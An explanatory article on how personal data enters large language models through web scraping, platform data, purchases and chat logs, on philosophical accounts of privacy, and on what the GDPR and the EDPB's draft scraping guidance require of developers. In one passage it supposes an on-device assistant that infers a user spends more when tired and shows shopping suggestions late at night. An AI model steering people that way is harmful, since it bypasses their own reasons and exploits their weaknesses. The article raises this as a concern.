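# Whether AI can be built without compromising privacy and agency

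## Personal data, model training, privacy and agency

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on enormous quantities of existing text, much of it from the web. A good deal of that text is about particular people who never expected anyone to use it this way. Users also tell chatbots about their jobs, illnesses and families, and some of the companies that run chatbots sell advertising. Whether developers can build these systems without compromising people's privacy, or their control over their own choices, depends on what happens to personal information at each step of training and use.

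### One forum post

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman with epilepsy joins a small support forum in 2014. Her username is her first name and birth year, and her profile gives her town. She writes that her seizures have come back, that she has stopped driving and that she has not told her employer. Anyone can read the forum without logging in. A dozen people reply, and she eventually forgets about it.

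Some months later a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies, reaches the forum. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, runs such a crawler across the web and publishes the results as archives. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), a curator usually then filters the archive into a dataset, which developers download and use to train models. Hong and colleagues audited captioned images rather than forum threads, from a dataset of 12.8 billion samples drawn from Common Crawl's snapshots of 2014 to 2022. Although the curators had tried to clean the dataset, Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in it, and they estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show people's résumés.

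Companies train language models on text from the same archives, so the woman's post could well be in a training set. She has no practical way of finding out. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledges in its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that its datasets may include some personal information, despite steps to reduce it.

Suppose a woman has posted online about hiding her epilepsy at work, and a stranger later asks a chatbot what that is like. The answer may reflect patterns from thousands of posts, including hers, and reveal nothing about her. The model may also reproduce her sentences or connect her name with the condition. Outsiders cannot check this with most commercial models, because the developers do not share the training data. The OLMo models are an exception. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that searches their full training data, several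 trillion words and word-pieces, for passages that match a model's answer word for word, in about 4.5 seconds on average. A match proves that the words were in the data, but not that the model got them from that particular document, because common phrases occur in many places.

The advertising profile is built differently. Suppose the woman herself uses the free version of ChatGPT and asks how to get to work without a car. OpenAI began showing ads to some American users in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses ads by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and ad interactions. It keeps ads away from health topics, but commuting isn't one, so she might well see an ad for an electric bicycle. The bicycle company doesn't see her chats and receives only total views and clicks.

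On that description, the profile is built from what she types now, not from what she wrote in 2014. Her 2014 posts could still affect which ads she sees, however. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* lists "custom audiences" among OpenAI's advertising tools, which in online advertising usually means lists of people an advertiser already wants to reach. A data broker that had scraped the forum could in principle supply such a list, although OpenAI promises guardrails against narrow targeting. Personalisation also depends on where she lives. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT ads hit Europe on Monday, but not the personalized kind* reported that when the ads reached Europe in August 2026, OpenAI was launching them without personalisation in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

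### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The developer splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. The model takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that the model writes an answer by repeating this prediction, adding one word at a time.

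Training makes the predictions better. Say the woman's post contains the words "I have not told my employer". The training program feeds in "I have not told my" and looks at the probability p that the model gives to the word that really follows. It then computes an error, the loss:

loss = −ln p

If the model gave "employer" a probability of 2 per cent, the loss is about 3.9. At 50 per cent it would be about 0.7, and at 100 per cent it would be zero. Next the program works out the gradient, which is a list showing, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up a little. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

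new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient for that weight)

In practice, the training program averages the loss over a large batch of passages before each adjustment to the model's weights, so one forum post contributes only slightly to the change. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments produce a model that handles grammar, facts and tone, because all of these help predict the next word.

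This arithmetic matters for privacy because the model contains only the post's effect on the weights, mixed with the effects of everything else it was trained on. There is no entry under the woman's name for an engineer to look up or delete. Often nobody could recover the post from the weights, but sometimes they could, and repetition in the training data makes this more likely. That is why OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* lists the removal of duplicates among its privacy measures.

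Pre-training is the long first run on general data. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as example conversations that show how a helpful assistant responds. Some of this fine-tuning data can come from users. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company retains certain data from people's interactions to improve its models, though by default it excludes what business customers type.

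Fine-tuning can change what a model does with information without removing the information. OpenAI reports on its *Consumer privacy* page that it trains its models to decline requests for private details about real people, such as addresses. This training is useful, but a model that declines to give an address may still have it encoded in its weights, and a user who phrases the request differently may get it.

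Prompt processing happens when someone uses the finished model. Engineers call this stage inference, but that word is better kept for deductions about people. The model computes predictions from the user's text without changing its weights, so nothing the woman types about her commute alters the model at that moment. But the text normally reaches the provider's computers, and the provider may store it, consult it when choosing ads, or add it to a later round of fine-tuning. Prompt processing can also bring in personal data that was never in the training set. For example, a user might paste in a friend's medical letter, or the chatbot might search the web and find the old forum thread.

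### What counts as personal data

The most influential definition of personal data comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, in force since 2018. Its first chapter, *General provisions*, defines the term as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone can single them out, directly or indirectly, by a name, location data, an online identifier, or facts about their body, health, finances or culture.

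According to the European Commission's *Data protection explained*, separate pieces of information count as personal data when together they can lead to a particular living person. The woman never gave her surname, but that does not help the developer much, because a first name, a birth year, a small town and a diagnosis may well be enough to identify her. Replacing her username with a code would not change this if somebody could still use the data to re-identify her.

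It also doesn't matter that the forum was open to all. Hong and colleagues point out that the GDPR has no general exemption for publicly accessible information, whereas California's privacy statute excludes much of what people have made public themselves. The definition determines whether the GDPR's rules can apply to her post, but what they require of a developer is a separate question.

### Three accounts of privacy

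The difference between California and the EU reflects an older disagreement among philosophers and lawyers about what privacy is.

One answer is that privacy is secrecy, so information stops being private once others have it. William Parent came close to this view in 1983. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy*, he held that people lose privacy only when others acquire facts about them that are not already in newspapers, court records or other public documents. On his view, releasing a documented fact again takes no privacy away, even years later and to a far larger audience. If an open forum counts as a public document, a developer who scrapes it has invaded nobody's privacy.

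The secrecy account gives a clear test, but the test gives odd results. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* offers medical records as a counterexample. Many people in a health system know what is in them, so they are hardly secret, yet almost everyone regards them as private. The account also ignores how hard information is to find. A remark on page 40 of a forgotten thread is technically public, but only a few people will ever read it. Legal scholars call this "practical obscurity", and a scraper destroys it by gathering scattered remarks into one searchable place.

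A second answer is that privacy is control. In 1967, Alan Westin described it as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Charles Fried added that friendship and trust depend on this control, since we tell close friends what we would not tell colleagues. This account fits the woman's case much better, because she chose her audience and her employer was not in it. Consent forms and privacy settings are based on the same idea.

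Control over personal data is hard to exercise because people cannot decide whether to disclose something when they don't know they are disclosing it. They cannot refuse a crawler they have never heard of, and others may deduce even the facts they guard. Hong and colleagues recall the well-known story of the retailer Target, whose analytics identified a teenager's pregnancy from everyday purchases. A few questions about trains, bicycles and driving licences might similarly reveal that someone has epilepsy.

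The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has a more basic objection, which leads to the third account. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, argues that people who complain about privacy are objecting to inappropriate flows of information, not only to a loss of secrecy or control. Every social setting, such as medicine, banking or friendship, has norms about who may pass what to whom. A flow that respects these norms has what Nissenbaum calls "contextual integrity". To describe a flow, one has to name the actors (the person concerned, the sender and the recipient), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which it passes. When someone applies for a mortgage, for example, a credit bureau sends the bank a credit report on the condition that the applicant has signed a waiver. Control by the person concerned is one transmission principle,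 and others include "in confidence", "as required by law" and "sold".

The woman shared information about her health on the forum with people who had the same condition, on the unwritten understanding, roughly, that members told each other such things to help each other. When a company scrapes her post, the information stays the same, but it now goes to the company, and perhaps to everyone who uses its model, on commercial terms. A post can therefore be misused even if it was never secret.

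Nissenbaum accepts that a new flow of data that breaks a norm is sometimes better than the old one, so the next step is to compare them. This means considering who gains and who is harmed, whether the shift in power is fair, and whether the new flow serves or damages the purposes of the setting the data came from. For the forum, one would have to count both the strangers with epilepsy who get a useful answer from a chatbot in the middle of the night and the members who stop writing candidly once they know that companies are collecting their posts. A support forum is not much use if people hold back. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about medicine, where loose access to records can lead people to avoid diagnosis.

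That leaves plenty of room for judgement. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, observes that new technologies have no settled norms, so the analyst must first choose an older setting to compare them with, as scholars once compared search engines with public libraries. A model that trains on a forum might resemble a reader who learns from it, or equally a stranger who sits in on a support group and records it, and the choice of comparison almost decides the case. Diamantis expects that companies would usually get to make that choice in court, because they have better lawyers and more practice. This is a strong reason not to make the theory a rule for judges to apply. It is a much weaker objection to using the theory to describe what changed when the post left the forum, and Diamantis does not offer a replacement.

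### Agency, and how it differs from privacy

Agency is a person's capacity to form aims and act on them for reasons they could recognise as their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Beate Roessler's related idea of autonomy as being at least part-author of one's own biography. Some writers, and for a long time the US Supreme Court, have treated the freedom to make personal decisions as a kind of privacy, called "decisional privacy". For AI it is clearer to keep privacy and agency separate, because a technique that stops information about a person from spreading may not protect their ability to make their own decisions.

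Privacy and agency are connected. In a 1983 case about the census, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them are less free to make their own plans. Someone who stops asking questions online after hearing about scraping has lost some freedom, even though nobody has tried to influence them.

A system can harm privacy or agency without harming the other. For example, an assistant that runs entirely on a user's phone and sends no data elsewhere could infer from the user's messages that they spend more when tired, then show them shopping suggestions at eleven at night. The assistant is steering the user even though no data has leaked. A model that prints someone's phone number when a stranger asks for a local plumber leaks personal data without steering anyone.

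ChatGPT's ads are a milder, real example of personal data shaping what a user sees without leaving the company that holds it. OpenAI says the ads do not influence the chatbot's answers. It labels them, separates them from the answers and lets users turn off personalisation. The labels matter a lot, because a user who knows that something is an ad can discount it. Much influence is also harmless or welcome, such as a pharmacist's warning or a friend's good argument. The worry is about influence that bypasses a person's reasons, which is roughly what critics mean by manipulation. This can be hard to detect from outside, because people who were nudged into buying something often come up with reasons for it afterwards.

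So there are three questions to ask about any AI system that uses personal data:

- Did the developer take the data fairly, given the setting in which people shared it?
- Does the data leak, so that somebody learns from the system what they should not?
- Does anyone use the data to steer the person it describes?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if every member of the forum agreed to the scraping, the model might still recite their posts to strangers. A model that never recites its training data may still have been trained on data that its developer should not have taken. The ad for the electric bicycle could appear even if the developer had never used the forum's posts, since it depends only on the woman's own question about getting to work.

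## How personal data enters AI systems

Developers want very large amounts of text for training and are mostly not trying to learn about the people in it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in its *Model training notice* that it is not looking for information about particular individuals, though some of what it gathers will incidentally contain names and other personal details.

### Why developers want so much text

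In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text. They found that the loss, the prediction error that training reduces, falls in a regular way as the model or the data grows. The pattern is a power law, which means roughly that each doubling of the data cuts the reducible part of the error by the same fraction. Researchers call such patterns scaling laws. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

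loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict every next word.

Training compute rises with the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade a bigger model against more text. Hoffmann and colleagues put the best balance at roughly 20 tokens per weight. For a model the size of their own Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, that is 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion English words, the length of some ten million novels. The formula then gives a loss of about 1.94 (1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163). Doubling the text lowers the last term to 0.134 and the loss to about 1.91.

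A trillion extra words lowers the average loss only slightly, but small drops can mean noticeably better answers, and according to the formula, more text always helps. Some developers go far past 20 tokens per weight, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a larger one. In 2024, Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight.

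The formula counts tokens regardless of whose text they come from, so a token from a post about seizures counts the same as one from a washing machine manual. Personal data gets in because the open web is the obvious place to find trillions of tokens, and even the web is running short of text. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that developers admit to having scraped about as much English text as they can, and that more and more websites block their crawlers. This gives developers a reason to pay for text and to collect it from their own customers.

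Some researchers doubt that models need this much text if the text is better. Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft tested this idea in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) by training a model with 1.3 billion weights on about 7 billion tokens of carefully selected code and artificial textbooks. It solved 50.6 per cent of a standard set of programming exercises, while StarCoder, a model twelve times larger trained on a trillion tokens, solved about 34 per cent. This is good evidence that a developer who wants one narrow skill can use far less data, but weaker evidence about general assistants, which have to handle whatever people ask. The textbooks were also generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was trained on web text, so the small model still depended indirectly on scraping.

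### Scraping the web

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national privacy regulators coordinate, published a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The guidelines distinguish targeted from untargeted scraping by how narrow the instructions are. A targeted scraper might collect only pages in Danish, or only pages on one topic. An untargeted scraper starts from a list of addresses, saves each page and adds every link it finds to the list. A short list can grow to cover a large part of the internet this way, and the developer may have little idea what personal data the scraper has collected.

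The EDPB describes four steps in turning web pages into training data. The developer first chooses the sources and decides what to leave out, such as sites that don't allow crawlers. The scraper then copies the pages into storage. Next, the developer cleans the data by removing web code and duplicates and putting dates and numbers into one format. Finally, the developer discards low-quality pages and stores the rest in a form that a training program can read.

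The first step matters most for the woman on the epilepsy forum. A developer could exclude health forums before collecting anything. If the scraper just follows links, it may reach the forum from a blog, and ordinary cleaning will do little to protect her, because quality filters keep clear, well-written posts. Removing the personal details takes a filter built for that purpose.

### What audits have found

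Outsiders can count personal data only in datasets they can access. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) searched the Pile, a public collection of 383 billion tokens from websites, research papers, patents, subtitles and other sources. They wrote patterns to match the format of email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) and North American phone numbers, then checked a sample of the matches by hand and reduced the totals to account for false matches.

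The search found 16.4 million apparent email addresses, of which an estimated 12.6 million were real, and 7.8 million apparent IP addresses, of which an estimated 4.4 million were real. Phone numbers were much harder to identify. Of about 1.3 million matches without a country code, only an estimated 278,000 were genuine, because many ten-digit numbers are not phone numbers. For example, 2147483647, a limit that programmers often use, begins with a Dallas area code.

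The email figure is about one address for every 30,000 tokens. At that rate, the 1.4 trillion tokens in the example above would contain about 46 million addresses, though this is only an illustration, because datasets differ and some developers filter them. The count also includes repeats and company addresses. But pattern matching only finds text with a fixed format, so it would miss a sentence such as "I have not told my employer", which may do more harm than an email address.

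Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of captioned images. They downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of it (12.8 million samples) and used software to read any text in the images. A search for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" produced 3,634 images they could open, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. They then looked for each person online and counted a résumé as real only if at least three details, such as a job title or graduation year, matched a public profile or news report. This left 168 résumés, from which they estimated that the whole dataset contains at least 136,000. The estimate is cautious because the check excluded people without a public profile.

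Some of the résumés disclosed religion, disability or a criminal record. Hong and colleagues also found photographs whose metadata included precise location coordinates that cameras may add without the owner noticing, and an image of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition.

CommonPool's curators supplied a tool that blurs faces. To test it, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images and checked by hand the 1,445 in which only the second detector found a face. The face was human in 854 of them, which suggests that the tool misses faces in 100 to 119 million images across the full set. Most of those faces are tiny and would be hard to recognise, so the estimate somewhat overstates the harm.

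### Platforms, purchases and licences

A company that runs a social network or a search engine already holds its users' data, so it does not need to scrape it. King and colleagues found that Meta trains AI on posts, photos and captions from its products, but not on private messages. Microsoft's policy covers data from its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with its ads. If someone posted holiday photos for friends in 2012, Nissenbaum's account of privacy would treat training AI on them as a new flow of information.

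Developers also buy data. Anthropic's list of sources includes datasets that it buys or obtains by agreement, some of them non-public datasets from businesses. King and colleagues found that OpenAI and Meta license data too, and they cite reports that Google has paid for material from the discussion site Reddit. The people whose posts are licensed are not usually party to the agreement between the companies.

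An AI company can also receive purchase records. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) describes an April 2026 policy under which OpenAI receives such data from advertisers, in the context of advertising rather than model training.

### Conversations with chatbots

Chats differ from scraped text because the user has at least some relationship with the company. They can also be far more revealing than a search query. King and colleagues note that a form might record that someone has HIV, while a conversation might also bring out how they caught it.

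King and colleagues read 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, to find out what the companies do with chats. The main privacy policies often left out important details that appeared in help pages, so the researchers needed six documents for OpenAI alone. The table gives their main findings, including a change Anthropic made later that year.

| Developer | Trains on consumer chats by default | How long it keeps chats | Users under 18 |
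|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently, judging by a notice in its chatbot | Some or all indefinitely | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Yes, since autumn 2025 | 5 years, or 30 days if the user opts out of training | Not accepted |
| Google | Yes | 18 months by default; 3 years if a human reviewer sees the chat | Trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in |
| Meta | Yes | Some or all indefinitely | Accepted from 13, with no stated exception from training |
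| Microsoft | Yes | Deletes periodically | Accepted, but no training on their chats |
| OpenAI | Yes | Some or all indefinitely | Accepted from 13, with no stated exception from training |

All six companies also appear to keep some chats indefinitely for purposes such as safety investigations. King and colleagues infer from Meta's and OpenAI's silence that both probably train on teenagers' chats, an inference that is reasonable but not certain.

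Anthropic was the last of the six to train by default. In August 2025, it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that users could choose whether their chats were used for training. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October to decide, after which they had to choose before continuing. The change applied only to new or resumed chats and excluded business customers. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since Anthropic could now use chats unless the user disabled the setting. Both descriptions are accurate. A mandatory pop-up is better than a setting people never see, but people in a hurry tend to accept the default.

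In late 2026, people who didn't want OpenAI or Anthropic to train on their chats still had to opt out. OpenAI stated in March that it trains ChatGPT on conversations by default. *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, describes the same arrangement in the American version that took effect on 10 September. Anthropic revised its policy in July and again in September. Under the July wording, which ConductAtlas reproduces, Anthropic may train on chats unless the user opts out. Even after an opt-out, it uses conversations that it has flagged for safety review or that the user has reported. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* still lists opting out in the account settings as the user's remedy after the September revision.

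Safety is also a reason to collect and keep more data. Since June, Anthropic (2026) has required prompts to its most powerful models, the Mythos class, to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers the models, so that it can look for misuse. The July policy also allows Anthropic to ask for proof of age or identity, which may involve a passport photo or a face scan, so keeping children off a service can mean collecting more data about other users.

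Microsoft defends training on chats by default by saying that a wider range of real conversations helps its models with regional languages and cultural references, and an opt-in sample would leave out most people. But developers generally exclude business customers' chats unless the customer agrees, so they can evidently do without some very useful data when the customer has the power to insist.

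### Files and accounts opened to assistants

An assistant that can read a user's email or calendar takes in much more than the user types. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the July 2026 revision added details about longer tasks and connected apps. In the wording that ConductAtlas reproduces, anything Claude retrieves from a connected service becomes part of the user's "Inputs", which Anthropic may use for training. The policy seems to allow training on a retrieved email, though this does not show that Anthropic does so. Some connections stay open until the user switches them off.

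Claude may also send the user's instructions and files to the other service, which handles them under its own policy. Anthropic makes the user responsible for having permission to share what the assistant can see, which is a heavy burden for someone with fifteen years of other people's emails.

### Why opt-outs work poorly

Opting out helps only with a user's own future chats, and most people never change a default. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone", which makes turning it off feel a little selfish. Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* to remove a deleted conversation from its storage within 30 days, and it excludes deleted chats from future training. But deleting a conversation does not change a model that has already trained on it, and the EDPB notes that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques.

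People who never used the service have no opt-out setting. The woman on the epilepsy forum would have to guess which datasets contain her post and then contact the curators of each one. Some curators offer search tools, but Hong and colleagues point out that a stalker could use the same tools to find someone else's photographs. When one person discovered their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier image set, a member of the team behind it replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

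Website owners can use robots.txt, a small file, to ask crawlers to stay away on their users' behalf. Compliance is voluntary, and the request doesn't affect existing copies. Many sites began blocking AI crawlers in 2023, after the last of the web snapshots used to build CommonPool was taken. The dataset is a list of links with captions, so everyone who downloads it scrapes the images again, and the standard download tool ignored robots.txt at the time of the audit. When Hong and colleagues ran the tool in April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the links failed, about a fifth of those because the site refused access. Earlier users had already downloaded those images, and the captions remain in the list. Hong and colleagues also traced a military document showing someone's social security number to a social media account in that person's name. The crawler had found a copy on a different site, so deleting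 the original post would not have kept the document out of the dataset.

The hardest case is information about a person that somebody else supplies. The résumés in CommonPool include referees' phone numbers and the birth dates of applicants' children. According to ConductAtlas' summary of its policy, OpenAI collects contacts from users' address books. If the woman with epilepsy never uses a chatbot but her sister asks one how to support her, the setting that controls training on that conversation is in the sister's account.

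## What the GDPR requires of developers who train on personal data

The woman with epilepsy has no account with the company that scraped her post, so she has no setting to change. She still has rights under the GDPR, because the regulation puts duties on whoever decides to use personal data, even if they have never dealt with the people the data describes.

Suppose a company in Ghent wants to sell a general-purpose chatbot. It plans to crawl the web, keep whatever text looks well written and train a model on it. The crawler will reach the epilepsy forum. The EDPB's draft on web scraping, adopted in July 2026, is the fullest official account of what the law requires in this situation. It covers private organisations that scrape other people's websites, but not companies that train on their own users' data.

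The draft could still change. Consultation closed on 30 October, and as of mid-November the EDPB's website listed only the first version. The law firm Reed Smith does not expect the final text before the end of the year (*EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, 2026).

### Who answers for the data

Most of the duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, even if another body runs the crawler. If the Ghent company hires a contractor and tells it in writing which sources and kinds of data to collect, the company will generally be the controller and the contractor a "processor" acting on its instructions. If two firms develop a model and choose the data sources together, they are joint controllers, even if only one of them does the scraping.

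If the company trains on an archive that someone else scraped, each party is responsible for its own processing, according to the EDPB. The company therefore needs its own legal basis for the training, and the archive's maker is not in principle responsible for what the company does with the archive.

Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping* (2026) cites an earlier EDPB warning that businesses using other companies' models can also face enforcement action if they fail to assess whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully to build the model.

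### Whether "training a general model" is a purpose

Purpose limitation means that a company must collect personal data for a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose, and must not later use it for an incompatible one. An employer that collects bank details to pay wages meets this rule easily. A company training a general-purpose model has more trouble meeting it, because the model will write poems, fix code and answer medical questions, and nobody knows in advance how customers will use it.

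The EDPB is fairly lenient about this. It accepts that a developer may not yet have decided on a precise use, and recommends describing the objective instead, by stating whether the model is for commercial, public or research ends, and whether it is for internal use or for others. A developer could therefore probably describe its purpose as "training a language model for a commercial chatbot open to the public", but probably not as "developing AI". But the EDPB gives this advice in its discussion of legitimate interest. The draft has only two sentences on purpose limitation itself, one of which refers readers to an earlier opinion, so it hardly addresses the objection that a purpose this broad excludes almost nothing.

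The rule still has some force. If the company kept the scraped pages and later sold advertisers a list of people who had written about seizures, it could hardly claim that this was compatible with training a chatbot. But because the rule limits how the company uses the data, such as old forum posts, it would do little to prevent the company from licensing the trained model to a recruitment firm to rank applicants.

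*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes closing this gap by attaching a purpose to the trained model as well, whether or not the model counts as personal data. Regulators would then look at where and how someone uses the model. This would be a new rule rather than an interpretation of the present one, but it would address a risk that rules about training data mostly miss.

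### Why developers rarely ask for consent

The GDPR has six legal bases for processing personal data, but only two of them, consent and legitimate interest, could suit a company that scrapes strangers' posts. The other four are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests and a public task.

Consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The Ghent company has no relationship with the people on the pages it scrapes and usually no way to reach them, and some of them don't know that they appear online. According to the EDPB, neither posting on an open page nor the lack of a robots.txt file on a website counts as consent to scraping.

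Developers have another reason to avoid relying on consent: people can withdraw it. They may then demand that the company erase their data if it has no other legal ground for using it, and the company can't easily remove that data from a model it has already trained.

### The three conditions of legitimate interest

Private developers generally rely on legitimate interest, the legal basis in Article 6(1)(f). The developer must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people whose data is used must not outweigh it.

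Having a legitimate interest is the easiest requirement to meet. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB lists developing a conversational agent to assist users as a possible example, and the interest can still qualify if the developer makes money from the agent.

Necessity is harder to show. The company has to ask whether the processing will serve its purpose and whether an equally effective but less intrusive method exists. The EDPB suggests narrower collection, pseudonymised data or synthetic data, which is artificial text used in place of real text. Even if less text makes a worse model, a company that needs a trillion tokens doesn't necessarily need the contact details among them. Subramani and colleagues found one email address per 30,000 tokens in the Pile. At that rate, deleting every address would remove about 0.03 per cent of the text,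 even if each took up ten tokens.

Personal stories are harder to do without, since a chatbot that had never read any would be bad at talking to people about their lives. But it could probably learn almost as much from the woman's post with her username and town removed, so the necessity condition is a better argument for removing identifiers than for leaving out everything people write about themselves.

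The balancing test will decide most cases, and it has no formula. The table lists the main considerations in the EDPB's draft.

| Consideration | Helps the company | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone could open the page | Readers had to log in |
| The site's position | It told users that others might scrape their posts | It tried to keep crawlers out |
| Source of the information | People published it about themselves | It came from a directory they may not know about |
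| Content | Little that is private | Health, money, location or children |
| Scale | Chosen sources and periods | Every link the crawler finds |
| Safeguards | Extra measures suited to the risks | None |

Much depends on whether people could reasonably expect developers to train on their data. In the EDPB's examples, users can expect training on their uploads if a freely accessible platform permits scraping and tells them about it, but not if the platform blocks crawlers and states that it doesn't allow AI training on users' data. A privacy notice on the developer's own website isn't enough to create that expectation.

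The epilepsy forum falls between the two. It was open to everyone and did nothing to stop crawlers, which helps the company. But people used it to discuss an illness, and hardly anyone posting there in 2014 could have foreseen chatbots. The EDPB says people today may be aware that others reuse what they publish, but it does not say they always expect this, whatever the purpose or kind of data.

The harms on the other side of the balance include a "chilling effect", where people censor themselves because they feel watched. The EDPB mentions that a model connected to a web search tool might identify people who meant to write anonymously. This is a worry for someone who posted under her first name and birth year.

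Children get special weight because Article 6(1)(f) mentions them specifically. The EDPB wants developers to exclude sites used mainly by minors. That is sensible, but it will miss some data about children, such as the detailed descriptions of their seizures that parents post on an epilepsy forum.

### Safeguards and the right to object

If the balancing test goes against the company, it can try to change the result with what the EDPB calls mitigating measures. It might exclude risky sources, publish an updated list of the sites it scrapes, delete unneeded data quickly, or reduce the chance that the model repeats its training text. These measures are meant to go beyond what the law already requires. The EDPB (2024) also drew this distinction in its opinion on AI models.

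The draft recommends excluding sensitive sites and pseudonymising data as ways to comply with data minimisation, which is compulsory, but then lists both again as mitigating measures. A company could easily claim credit for mitigation when it had only done what the law already required. The final version should make clear which measures go beyond those requirements.

In another of the EDPB's examples, an organisation that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator, and takes no steps to protect the data or prevent misuse, can't rely on legitimate interest. In a further example, a developer of a text system generally can if it uses only freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public about themselves, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation and problematic output, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights.

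The second example is less reassuring for developers than it looks, because a company that collects data simply by following links can't say that everyone in its dataset chose to be there. For example, the referees named in other people's résumés didn't choose to be included.

When a company relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 lets people object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override their interests, or needs the data for legal claims. A woman who has posted about her epilepsy could object, for instance, because her employer doesn't know about it. The company can drop her post if she objects before training, but after training the post has already affected the model's weights.

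So the EDPB suggests that companies go further and voluntarily let people object in advance. A company could keep an opt-out list where people identify their accounts on particular sites, and its crawler would skip those accounts.

Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University, argues against this approach in *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training*, an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Moerel thinks an opt-out makes sense for a company's own users, but that offering one for scraped data would require a global database of everyone who objects. People who had never heard of the database would also be worse off if developers treated their silence as permission. Moerel gives the example of an 80-year-old grandmother who forgets to opt out.

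Moerel would rather have safeguards that protect people whether or not they act, such as anonymising or pseudonymising data straight after collection. That seems like the right priority, but an opt-out list can still help, because the woman knows which post worries her and a general filter may miss it. The company could offer the list as long as it still filters the data.

### Health, religion and other special categories

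The sentence about the woman's seizures contains health data, so passing the balancing test is not enough to use it. Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and certain genetic and biometric data. To use any of it, the company needs one of the exceptions in Article 9(2) as well as a legal basis under Article 6.

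Explicit consent is impractical for the reasons already given. The exceptions for research and for substantial public interest need backing in EU or national law. The most promising exception for a scraper covers data that the person has "manifestly made public".

*The legal bases for processing of non-sensitive and sensitive data* (Korff, 2024) shows how narrowly the Court of Justice of the European Union reads the exception for data that people have manifestly made public. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that people manifestly make public the information they enter on websites and apps only if they have explicitly chosen beforehand, knowing the facts, to open it to an unlimited number of people. In 2024 the Court accepted that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems might have made his sexual orientation public by mentioning it at a panel discussion that was streamed online, but held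 that this alone did not entitle Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation.

The woman posted on an open forum, but it is less clear whether she knowingly addressed the whole internet, since many people who join a support group think only of its members. If her sister had written the post, the exception would not apply, because the woman herself would have made nothing public.

The company can't reliably avoid collecting sensitive data, because it often can't tell what a page contains until it has copied it. Korff points out that copying is already processing, so filtering the data out a moment later doesn't undo the collection. Under the Court's case law, data is sensitive if it allows a protected fact to be revealed, whether or not the controller wants to know it and whether or not it is true. And if a controller collects data in bulk and can't separate the items at the time,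 a single sensitive item makes the whole set sensitive. On this reading, Article 9 applies to practically every large scrape.

### The search engine case

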